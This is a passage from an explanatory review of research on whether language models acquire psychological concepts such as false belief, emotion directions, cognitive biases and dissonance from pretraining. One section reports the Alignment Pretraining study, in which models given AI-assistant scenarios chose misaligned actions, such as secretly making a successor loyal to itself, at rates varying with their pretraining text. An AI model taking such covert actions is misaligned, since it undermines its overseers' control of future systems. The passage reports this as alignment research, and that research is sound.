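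Without the word "thinks", the 32B model was right 83% of the time when David was out and 75% of the time when he was there. A fixed preference for one place can't produce both scores, so pretraining alone had made the model sensitive to what David saw. The evidence is limited, since each percentage comes from 48 versions of just 12 stories.

Rivière and colleagues also asked simpler questions about what had happened in the stories. The 13B model learned to say where an object was at the start and end of a story before it learned to handle beliefs about the object, as one would expect if it worked out beliefs from events. But it had trouble saying who had put the object in its original location. When asked where Marta thinks the wine is, it favoured the garage, even though she had just moved the wine to the fridge. The model seems to have learned several partly separate habits rather than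 one consistent way of tracking who knows what.

Rivière and colleagues found that post-training markedly improved the 13B model's results on stories in which David is out and the question doesn't contain "thinks". These stories are the best test because the word can't prompt the answer. Post-training may have taught the model more about beliefs or made it use what it already knew. But in tests by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, post-training made the 32B model considerably worse at true beliefs, and across 17 models, training for extended reasoning lowered scores on false beliefs when the question lacked "thinks".

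### Emotion directions before post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared how the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to prompts before and after post-training. The responses before and after correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so much of the pattern existed before post-training. But on challenging prompts, the base model's responses account for only about 45% (0.67²) of the variation in the post-trained model's.

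In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated part of the study on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 205,200 new stories following the original design, and Hollowell derived directions for the same 171 emotions from Gemma's activations. The directions again differed most along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation for intensity was as high as in Claude (0.67), but it appeared only in later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

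Much of this map was already present in Gemma's token embeddings, which the model starts from before it uses any context. The correlation in the embeddings was 0.48 for pleasantness and 0.18 for intensity. The map therefore partly reflects the meanings of single words, as Sofroniew and colleagues suspected of their own map. This doesn't weaken the case that the map comes from pretraining, because Gemma learned its embeddings in pretraining too.

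Hollowell didn't steer the model, so the replication can't show that a base model uses its emotion directions. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models, some base and some instruction-tuned. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change of tone in 37 of 40 cases.

GPT-2 is the most useful of these models for this question because OpenAI released it in 2019, before developers routinely trained models to be assistants. When Jeong steered it from aggression towards calm, doubling the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 94.5% to 4.1%. A model with only 124 million parameters and no post-training can therefore have a direction that changes the emotional tone of its writing. Like the earlier work on small Llama and Qwen models, though, the experiment tested tone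 and not decisions.

These directions may become effective only late in pretraining. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on checkpoints of the open model CrystalCoder. Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which it rose sharply. Fear also became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which never worked as well. The model could already write angrily when told to before steering towards anger worked.

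Every checkpoint had first received a little training on dialogues, so these weren't pure base models. That training was the same for all of them, though, so differences between checkpoints should come from pretraining. A bigger problem is that the experiment used one steering strength throughout, which may have suited some checkpoints better than others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found usable directions for character traits very early in another model, so when steering starts to work may depend on the method and the model as well as the concept.

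### Connections that later training didn't supply

Another way to detect earlier learning is to teach a model one thing and see whether it also changes in related ways the training didn't cover. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases such a test on a theory by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief such as "I am incapable" affects a person's immediate reactions, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope.

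Wu and colleagues trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model received reactions reflecting one of six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The models then chose among six replies to new situations, one for each belief. Some situations involved topics left out of the training, such as coping, memory and explaining events. In these situations, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with an average of about 17% for each belief before training.

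A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful answers explains only part of this. Among replies with the right tone, models chose the belief they were trained on about half the time, compared with a third if they had split equally between the three beliefs. The effect also remained after the researchers controlled for similarity between the replies and the training text. The results didn't fit the theory perfectly, since models trained on the belief of being unlovable moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable".

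The models didn't learn from the training reactions how someone who feels incapable explains a failure or copes with one. They must have learned these connections earlier, but the experiment can't show whether this happened in pretraining or in an earlier round of post-training. It also can't show whether the connections came from books about therapy or from people writing about their lives. Wu and colleagues also point out that any theory that sorts beliefs about the self into the same three domains would make the same prediction.

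### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and later training more directly. They studied 32 cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgement), such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for anchoring, they might ask a model what percentage of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The model's bias score is the difference between its two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people.

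Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own instruction-tuning dataset. They trained each model on both datasets, running each combination three times with different random seeds. If biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should have similar bias scores. If they come from pretraining, the scores should be similar in models that started from the same pretrained model.

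One measure they used for this is the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance between a model's 32 bias scores and those of the other models in its group, and b is the average distance between its scores and those of the models in the other group. The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had trained on various instruction sets.

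Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal. When the researchers compared answers to individual scenarios, grouping by instruction data also did better than chance. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the pretrained model's effect doesn't come purely from its text.

The word "planted" in the title also needs care, because the base models showed little bias on the three measures for which Itzhak and colleagues report before-and-after scores. On one measure of how much a conclusion's believability sways a model's judgement of an argument, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before instruction tuning to −0.32 after it, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Something in the pretrained models seems to have determined the direction of the bias, but the bias appeared only after instruction tuning. Perhaps the base models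 weren't good enough at answering questions to show a consistent bias.

These results concern behaviour rather than concepts, since a number can influence a model's estimate even if the model has no concept of anchoring. They do show that post-training can bring out different behaviour in two models because the models already differed before it.

### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to test the effect of pretraining is to pretrain several models that differ only in their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this by varying the writing about artificial intelligence, to test whether stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power make a model more likely to behave that way.

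Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most writing about AI and repeated other documents to keep the amount of text the same. For the remaining two, they added computer-generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI systems act badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, gave it scenarios with two possible actions, and recorded how often it chose the misaligned action, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions, so that the other questions could test whether the effect generalised.

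| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after all four models received the same post-training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on added documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But post-training reversed the effect of the documents about misaligned AI, and the model trained on them also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

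This experiment is only an analogy for the claim that psychology books shape models in the same way. The added documents described what AI systems do, and the questions asked what an AI system would do, so the model only had to apply a description to the kind of thing it described. A psychology book describes people, so for it to change how an assistant behaves, the model would also have to apply what it learned about people to the assistant.

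The experiment also measured the models' choices, not which concepts they had. All four might have learned the concept of deception equally well and differed only in the probability they assigned to an AI deceiving. The researchers also had thousands of documents written for each covered question, whereas psychologists don't write thousands of accounts of the same dilemma to train language models.

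The study shows that a small change to the pretraining text can alter an assistant's behaviour after post-training, which makes it more plausible that psychology writing has a similar effect. It also shows that adding text and removing it can have very different effects. The researchers trained each model only once because pretraining is expensive, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

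### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and look for the documents that contributed to it. One method is the influence function, which estimates how much an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the training penalty on document z. The symbol ∇ shows how f and L change as θ changes, and H describes how the penalty over all the training text curves around θ. A positive influence means the document made the answer more likely. Calculating influence exactly would take far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers approximate it.

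No published study seems to have traced a model's answers on a psychological test to particular pretraining documents. The nearest examples are about other behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes research from 2023 that used influence functions to explain particular outputs. For one output, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert. *Story Imprinting* treats this as a sign that models use some of the same representations for human characters and for the assistant. One document is not much evidence, but if this is right, it would mean that models apply some of what they learn about people to the assistant, which couldn't be tested with the AI documents.

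Researchers have also continued a model's pretraining on selected text and looked for changes. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) did this with text from different fields and found that the models' scores on personality tests shifted. It tried to explain the shifts by features of the text, such as how often commands appear. These explanations came after the results and didn't always fit them. It also isn't clear that such scores measure human traits in a model.

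*Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that texts judging how people treat animals changed a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than texts describing the same scenes in concrete detail. If the same were true of psychology, a textbook that says desperate people take risks might affect a model more per word than a novel in which a desperate man takes one. However, pretraining text contains far more examples of people's psychology than statements about it, so the examples could still have the larger effect overall.

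Researchers can test whether concepts come from pretraining when a model's training data are public. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found emotion directions arranged by pleasantness in Apertus-8B, whose training data are all public. OLMo 2's data are public too. Researchers could take a false-belief story in which OLMo 2 correctly predicts that David will go to the garage, and look for the training documents that made this answer more likely. Near copies of the false-belief task would support the view that the model matches surface patterns, while comedies of misunderstanding would support the view that it models characters. Code with outdated copies and text about old photographs would support the view that it uses general mechanisms.

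### The experiment nobody has done

Attribution can identify documents that contributed to an answer, but a model might have learned the same thing from other documents if those had been missing. To find out whether a model needs a certain kind of text, researchers would have to train a new model without it. No published study appears to have done this with writing about psychology, although several researchers have proposed similar experiments. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for models whose pretraining text excludes the standard false-belief format. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) propose testing which kinds of language in pretraining improve theory of mind, because children's understanding of minds is linked to hearing words such as "know" and "believe".

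Linguists already have a suitable method, called filtered-corpus training. Researchers remove every example of some construction from a corpus, train a model on the rest and test whether it can still handle the construction. Jumelet (2024) used this method to study grammar in *Finding Structure in Language Models* and concluded that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

For psychology, the experiment would need to separate text that states claims about minds from text that displays minds at work:

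| Corpus | Text removed | Text removed for the matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | None |
| Without textbook psychology | Textbooks, research papers, questionnaires and self-help writing about minds | The same amount of similar writing on other subjects, such as geology |
| Without narrative mental-state language | Passages in stories, blogs and forums that say what people believe, want or feel | The same amount of text from the same sources that doesn't mention mental states |
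| Without either | Both of the above | Both of the above |

The controls matter because filtering a corpus also changes the makeup of the remaining text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports this problem in a study of grammar. Removing ordinary questions increased the proportion of the remaining questions that contained "wanna", and removing complex sentences may have made the rest of the corpus easier to learn from. A corpus without mental-state language might likewise have shorter sentences and less dialogue, so a model trained on it could do badly on stories for reasons unrelated to mental states. The control passages should therefore match the removed ones in length, difficulty and amount of dialogue. Researchers should then refill every corpus to the same size.

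Deciding what to remove would be difficult. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) discusses a similar proposal for consciousness and argues that removing mentions of consciousness isn't enough, because writing about perception, thought and experience would remain. A word list for beliefs would miss "as far as she knew" and "it never crossed his mind". Even a filter that caught every mention of a mental state would keep "Ruth ran to the kitchen for the money", which shows her false belief only through what she does. Removing all descriptions of what people do would leave hardly any stories, so the experiment could test the effect of language about minds but not the effect of descriptions of behaviour.

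For each kind of text, the effect of removal is the difference in accuracy between the matched control and the filtered model:

E = accuracy(control) − accuracy(filtered)

Researchers could then calculate whether one kind of text can make up for the loss of the other:

R = E(both) − E(textbook) − E(narrative)

Suppose removing textbook psychology lowers a model's score by 2 percentage points, removing narrative mental-state language lowers it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 30. Then R is 23 points, which would suggest that a model can learn the concept from either kind of text. An experiment that removed only one kind would have wrongly suggested that the text hardly mattered.

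The tests should use base models, because post-training on dialogues would put mental-state language back. They could include the stories about David and Marta, emotion directions, and pairs of prompts such as the ones about safe and dangerous doses of Tylenol. Researchers would also need to ask where the wine is and who moved it, to make sure that a filtered model can still follow a story. The four views of what models learn would then make different predictions:

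- Character modelling predicts that losing narrative mental-state language should do more harm than losing textbooks, especially to the model's ability to predict what characters do.
- If models pass false-belief tasks by surface matching, removing textbook psychology should lower their scores mainly by removing the test stories and close copies of them. Stories with an unfamiliar structure should be hard for every model, including the one trained on the full corpus.
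- If models use general machinery for outdated records, a model that has lost both kinds of text might still pass simple false-belief tasks, because it would still have learned from maps, photographs and code.
- Unapplied competence makes no clear prediction about which text matters, but reminders should help a filtered model only if it has still learned the concept.

The size of the models would depend on the concept. GPT-2's response to steering suggests that small models would be enough for emotional tone. Testing the understanding of false beliefs would need much larger models, because the Pythia models scored at chance even with unfiltered text, leaving no room for filtering to lower their scores. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and this design needs seven models, not counting repeat runs to measure random variation.

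A cheaper test could use models trained only on old text. Talkie-1930-13b was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used it to study how people predict its moral judgements. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a smaller model trained on text up to 1913. Neither model's training text should contain the false-belief task, which psychologists devised in the early 1980s, or the theory of cognitive dissonance, which dates from the 1950s. Both models' training text does contain older psychology and many novels.

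Nobody seems to have given these models psychological tests. Researchers would have to rewrite the stories for the period, perhaps by having Marta move the wine to the cellar, and should use base versions to avoid modern material from later tuning. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the 1930 model learned from about as little text as the Pythia models. But if the model responded correctly to what David had and hadn't seen, it couldn't have learned this from the false-belief task, which psychologists hadn't yet invented.

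## Whether models apply what they know about minds without being reminded

A model's knowledge about minds is of limited use if the model applies it only when asked about them. An assistant that answers a complaint or plans a surprise party has to notice without being reminded that what another person knows is relevant. Stating what someone knows is called explicit theory of mind, and using it to predict or judge their behaviour is called applied theory of mind.

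### One story and three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested both abilities with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

1. Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
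3. Judgement: she paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Gu and colleagues avoided words such as "sees" and "thinks", which often reveal the answer in false-belief stories. In one of their stories, Mary is shopping and a can has mould inside. To realise that she doesn't know about the mould, a model has to know that the can is opaque and that shoppers don't open cans before paying. Other stories involve medical products, second-hand goods, locked phones and cheating that nobody witnessed. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human reviewers all accepted.

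### How large the gap is

The current version of the paper covers 21 models, the newest of which is GPT-5, from August 2025. The table shows how often seven of them were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last four models in the table reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
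| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Most of the judgement scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models usually called Mary unreasonable for buying mouldy chips, even though they had answered that she didn't know about the mould. Three of the strongest models scored below 30% on every wording of the question. When people answered the questions for 50 of the stories, their scores fell much less between the awareness and judgement questions than the models' scores did.

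Later scores show a similar gap. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, used 297 of the stories and combined behaviour and judgement into one score. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 87.2% on awareness and 31.0% on behaviour and judgement combined, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90.2% and 55.4%. GPT-5.6-Luna ran at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without reasoning, so these results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

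One problem with the test is that the character is unaware in every story, so the right answers are always "no" for awareness, the unsuspecting action for behavior, and "reasonable" for judgment. A model that always said "no" would get full marks for awareness without understanding anything about Mary. If it also tended to pick the action that addressed the danger, it would show a large gap between explicit and applied theory of mind even though it had neither. Shapira and colleagues made the same complaint about Kosinski's stories, where the character was always wrong.

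The scores can be misleading. OpenJev-0.6B, one of the small models that Chung and colleagues tested, scored 83.5% on behaviour and judgement, far better than GPT-5.6-Luna, but only 3.7% on awareness. It nearly always answered that the character knew about the hidden problem, then chose the actions of someone who didn't. Its high score almost certainly reflects a preference for particular answers.

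The scores also depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. The same version of GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% on awareness for Gu and colleagues and 89.6% for Chung and colleagues, who used a different prompt and fewer stories. The gap between what models know about minds and what they apply is large in so many models that it probably isn't just an artefact of the format, but its exact size for any one model is unreliable.

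### Reminders, worked examples and training on the spot

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena and colleagues asked whether the gap arises because models have limited capacity or because they have a latent ability that they could use with the right help. They tested three kinds of help on three fairly small post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-oss-20B.

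The first was a reminder, which Gu and colleagues had introduced. The model answers the awareness question, and the researchers then place that question and the model's answer before the behaviour or judgement question. The second was a worked example, a behaviour question about a similar situation with its correct answer.

The third was test-time training, in which the researchers trained the model on the worked example instead of showing it in the prompt. They added a small set of adjustable numbers to the top quarter of the model's layers, took three training steps to make the correct answer more likely, and then asked the new question. They reset the added numbers before the next story.

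| Help | Llama: behaviour | Llama: judgement | Qwen: behaviour | Qwen: judgement | GPT-oss: behaviour | GPT-oss: judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% | 62.0% | 85.4% | 74.8% | 17.6% |
| Worked example | 66.0% | 14.0% | 60.5% | 45.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Test-time training | 37.1% | 26.4% | 55.0% | 74.5% | 71.4% | 5.3% |
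| Reminder and training | 69.7% | 33.7% | 66.4% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 18.7% |

Without help, Llama scored 99.4% on awareness but only 28.9% on behaviour, a gap that its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show. A reminder alone raised its behaviour score to 63.2% without changing the model. Adding test-time training to the reminder raised the score only a little further, and training by itself helped much less than a reminder.

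Saxena and colleagues take these gains as support for latent competence. But the worked examples also lowered judgement scores for Llama and Qwen. Llama's behaviour score more than doubled, while its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Qwen's behaviour score rose by about 10 points, and its judgement score fell by almost 29 points.

If the example had helped these models take account of what Mary knows, both scores should have risen, since both answers depend on her ignorance. The models may instead have copied a pattern. The example always contained a behaviour question whose correct answer was the action of someone who suspects nothing. A model could learn from this to choose the most ordinary action without considering what anyone knows. That would explain why the behaviour score rose, but not why the judgement score fell.

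By contrast, GPT-oss's judgement score rose with a worked example. It rose further, to 42.2%, when the example came from a different kind of situation, but this was still worse than guessing.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the method. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a reminder and had it reply with a letter, its judgement score fell from 54.6% to 27.2%. Saxena and colleagues used the same kind of reminder but compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer, and its score rose from 26.2% to 34.0%. The gains in behaviour prediction are more convincing, since they appeared with both methods.

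### Whether a reminder releases knowledge or supplies it

Saxena and colleagues accept that a gain from a reminder doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The reminder repeats the model's own answer, but its question also shows the model that Mary's knowledge is relevant.

Chung and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the question from the answer. They used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options instead of writing text, and asked it 200 behaviour questions from *SimpleToM* with different additions:

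| Added to the behaviour question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, with no answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

The question alone produced about two-thirds of the gain from the full reminder, although it contains no information about whether the character knows anything. Jev also did better with the opposite answer than with no addition, even though in most cases that answer was a false statement that the character knew. Part of the benefit therefore came from drawing attention to the character's awareness, whatever the answer was. The answer also mattered, since Jev scored 13 points higher with its own answer than with the opposite one.

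Chung and colleagues also found that Jev would have made the same 200 choices if its answer had been "no" every time. Its inferences about individual characters therefore added nothing beyond what a fixed "no" would have. This is another consequence of using a test in which nobody ever knows about the problem. These results come from one model, and the reminders had mixed effects in four smaller models of the same type.

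Similarly, general instructions to think about minds helped little unless they named the relevant mental state. When Gu and colleagues told three strong models to consider the mental states of everyone involved, the models' behaviour scores changed by between −2 and +6 points. When the researchers also told them to think about what each person was aware of, the scores rose by 19 to 25 points.

A reminder therefore seems both to draw out existing knowledge and to supply a missing step. The models could already identify Mary as unaware and could often predict what an unaware shopper would do, but they often failed to check whether she was aware. Using a concept unprompted means taking that step without a reminder, so success with one doesn't count as unprompted use, even if it shows that a model has the other abilities it needs.

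Sometimes a reminder helps only a little. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a test in which characters' beliefs and feelings change over five scenes and the model has to say how. They gave the models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene, a much fuller reminder than the one in *SimpleToM*. Qwen's overall score rose only from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0% and GPT-oss's from 13.0% to 14.5%, when guessing would score about 14%. These results are consistent with a limit on capacity, although a different layout for the table might have worked better.

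The gap doesn't appear in every result. On DynToM, Qwen scored 7 points higher on questions about how mental states change than on questions that only required identifying one. The tests also define "applied" differently, so a single number for the gap would combine measures of several abilities.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning counts as unprompted use

In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and call animal control. When they told it to think step by step, it wrote that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would be concerned about safety, and chose animal control. When they also told it to think about what each person was aware of, it wrote that the neighbour didn't know about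 the snake and chose the offer of help.

Reasoning should count as unprompted use if the model itself brings up the neighbour's ignorance. A general request to think step by step gives the model more room to do this, but it doesn't mention minds. An instruction to consider who is aware of what is a reminder in another form. The two instructions had very different effects on behaviour scores:

| Model | No instruction | "Think step by step" | Also told to consider awareness |
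|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 62.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2% | 57.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 77.2% | 92.7% |

On this view, GPT-4o and Claude made some unprompted use of what they knew about minds when they were allowed to reason, while Llama made no more than before. All three did much worse than when someone pointed them to the right consideration.

Models trained to reason need no such request, but their scores vary a lot. o1-preview had the best behaviour score, while GPT-5 and o1 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without any reasoning. Giving o1 more reasoning effort raised its score by about one point. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a similar pattern on other theory-of-mind tests. Qwen3 8B scored 0.648 on one test with reasoning and 0.705 without it, and o3 and o4-mini scored lower when made to reason for longer.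 Longer reasoning doesn't help if the model reasons about the snake but never considers what the neighbour knows.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. To test this, researchers could delete or reverse the reasoning's sentence about the neighbour's ignorance, let the model continue, and check whether its answer changes.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would need stories in which the character knows about the problem. In a second version of the Pringles story, a shop assistant could warn Mary about the mould before she reaches the cashier, so that she should report it or put the can back. A model that always chose the ordinary action would fail every minimal pair of this kind.

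The test should also avoid drawing attention to the answer. A model may choose "Report the moldy chips" simply because it repeats the most striking words of the story. Stories also rarely mention mold unless it is going to matter, so a model might reasonably predict that someone will find it. Researchers could let the model continue the story and have people judge whether the continuation fits what Mary knows. Those people would also take the test themselves.

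A control question that doesn't involve minds would help locate the failure. For example, a model could be asked whether the supermarket's till will accept the can, which it will, because the till reads only the barcode. If the model answers that the till will reject the can, it has trouble setting aside any striking fact, and its mistake about Mary would not be specific to minds. Answering correctly about the till but not about Mary would suggest a problem with applying what it knows about people.

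Some researchers have moved from stories to tasks in which a model has to act. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which a player has to persuade someone by revealing some facts and withholding others. In one condition, the player is told what the other person knows and wants. In the other, this information is hidden, and the player has to realise that it matters and ask for it. Comparing the two conditions shows how a model behaves when it isn't told about the other person's mental states, so this design is much closer than stories are to a test of spontaneous use.

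*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that people beat OpenAI's o3 in the hidden condition. But in two later experiments with more natural conversations, o3 was at least as persuasive as people, although it referred to the other person's mental states even less than it had in the game. A model may therefore succeed at a social task without using a concept of mind.

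Failure at such a task can be just as hard to interpret. In *EnactToM* (2026), models had to coordinate as agents in a simulated environment. On the hard tasks, seven leading models answered 45.0% of questions about beliefs correctly on average, but none reliably completed any task. Gemini-Pro, the best at the belief questions, scored 63.3% on them and completed 6.7% of the tasks in single attempts. Some of that difference is probably because planning and coordinating are difficult even when every agent knows everything. Testing the models on the same tasks with no hidden information would show how much.

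A model can also perform well without being able to say what it knows. *Position* (2024), which argues that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, separates predicting what another agent will do from adapting to that agent. It found that one trained reasoning model was better at adapting than at predicting. This is the reverse of the *SimpleToM* pattern, and a test that only asked questions could easily miss it.

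All of these studies examined what models wrote or did, so they leave open two versions of latent competence. A model might represent Mary's ignorance while processing the story but fail to use it, or it might infer her ignorance only when asked. Researchers could train a probe on stories with aware and unaware characters and apply it to runs in which the only question is about behaviour. If the probe detected Mary's ignorance in those runs, they could patch activations from the warned version into the unwarned one and see whether the prediction changed. If the probe detected her ignorance only after the awareness question appeared, the question itself would probably be prompting the inference.

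## Whether models behave as the psychology they have read describes

A model that predicts what a shopper will do with a can of mouldy chips is applying psychology to someone else. Its own behaviour may not follow the patterns that psychologists have found in people. Most people who rationalise a bad decision have never heard of cognitive dissonance, and a psychologist who lectures on it may rationalise as much as anyone. A language model could likewise explain cognitive dissonance correctly without showing it, or show it for reasons unrelated to what it has read on the subject.

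### The induced-compliance experiment

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* retells his example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. The smoker could quit, but is more likely to question the evidence or think of a grandmother who still chain-smokes at 90.

Psychologists often test the theory with an induced-compliance experiment, in which they persuade people to argue for something they oppose and then ask for their opinion. For example, someone who opposes single-payer healthcare might agree to help a researcher by writing an essay in favour of it. People who do this often view the policy more favourably afterwards. If an employer orders them to write the essay, their opinion changes little or not at all, because they can explain the essay by the order. Volunteers can't explain it that way, so they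 have to reconcile the essay with their earlier opinion.

Festinger attributed the change in attitude to discomfort. Daryl Bem argued instead that people infer their own attitudes from what they see themselves do. On either account, it matters who wrote the essay and whether the writer had a choice.

### What GPT-4o did after writing about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran this experiment on GPT-4o through ChatGPT's web interface, mostly in October 2024. In the first of their two preregistered studies, GPT-4o wrote one essay in each of 150 conversations. Fifty essays were in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 were against him, and 50 were about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was free to choose either side, but that they already had some essays for one side and needed more for the other.

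The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and that it shouldn't base its answers on the essay. It rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answers couldn't influence one another.

The average rating of Putin was 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after an unfavourable one, and almost exactly at the mean after the essay on the normal distribution. On the original scale, according to Harvard, freely choosing the favourable side over the unfavourable one raised the rating of Putin's leadership by 1.5 points and the rating of his effect on Russia by 2 points. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

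The second study tested whether choice mattered. It used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the prompts offered GPT-4o a choice, as before, and the other half ordered it to write a particular essay. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
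| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The apparent choice widened the gap by 0.56, or about a third, and the increase was statistically significant for both kinds of essay. Better arguments don't seem to explain the increase. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 Putin essays for qualities such as clarity and favourability, and controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

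However, three-quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was given no choice. People who write under orders usually change their opinion very little, so most of the gap doesn't match the human pattern. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two processes were at work. In one, the tone of the essay carries over into the ratings. In the other, which they call an analogue of human selfhood, GPT-4o adjusts its ratings to fit what it has apparently chosen to do.

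They also describe the effects as enormous by human standards, but that comparison is less impressive than it sounds. It uses Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s

For the two Putin essays, the effect size (d) was 4.2 with a choice and 3.2 without. People arrive at an experiment with very different opinions of a politician, which makes the standard deviation (s) large and d small. Repeated runs of GPT-4o are more like one person answering the same question 150 times, so s is small and even a modest change produces a large d.

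Dissonance also doesn't easily explain why the two essays in the first study moved GPT-4o's ratings by the same amount. An essay causes dissonance when it conflicts with the writer's view, so unless GPT-4o started out neutral, one essay should have caused more dissonance and changed the ratings more. Carry-over of tone would produce equal changes, and so might Bem's theory, because it doesn't require a conflict.

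### Whether the text in the context window is enough

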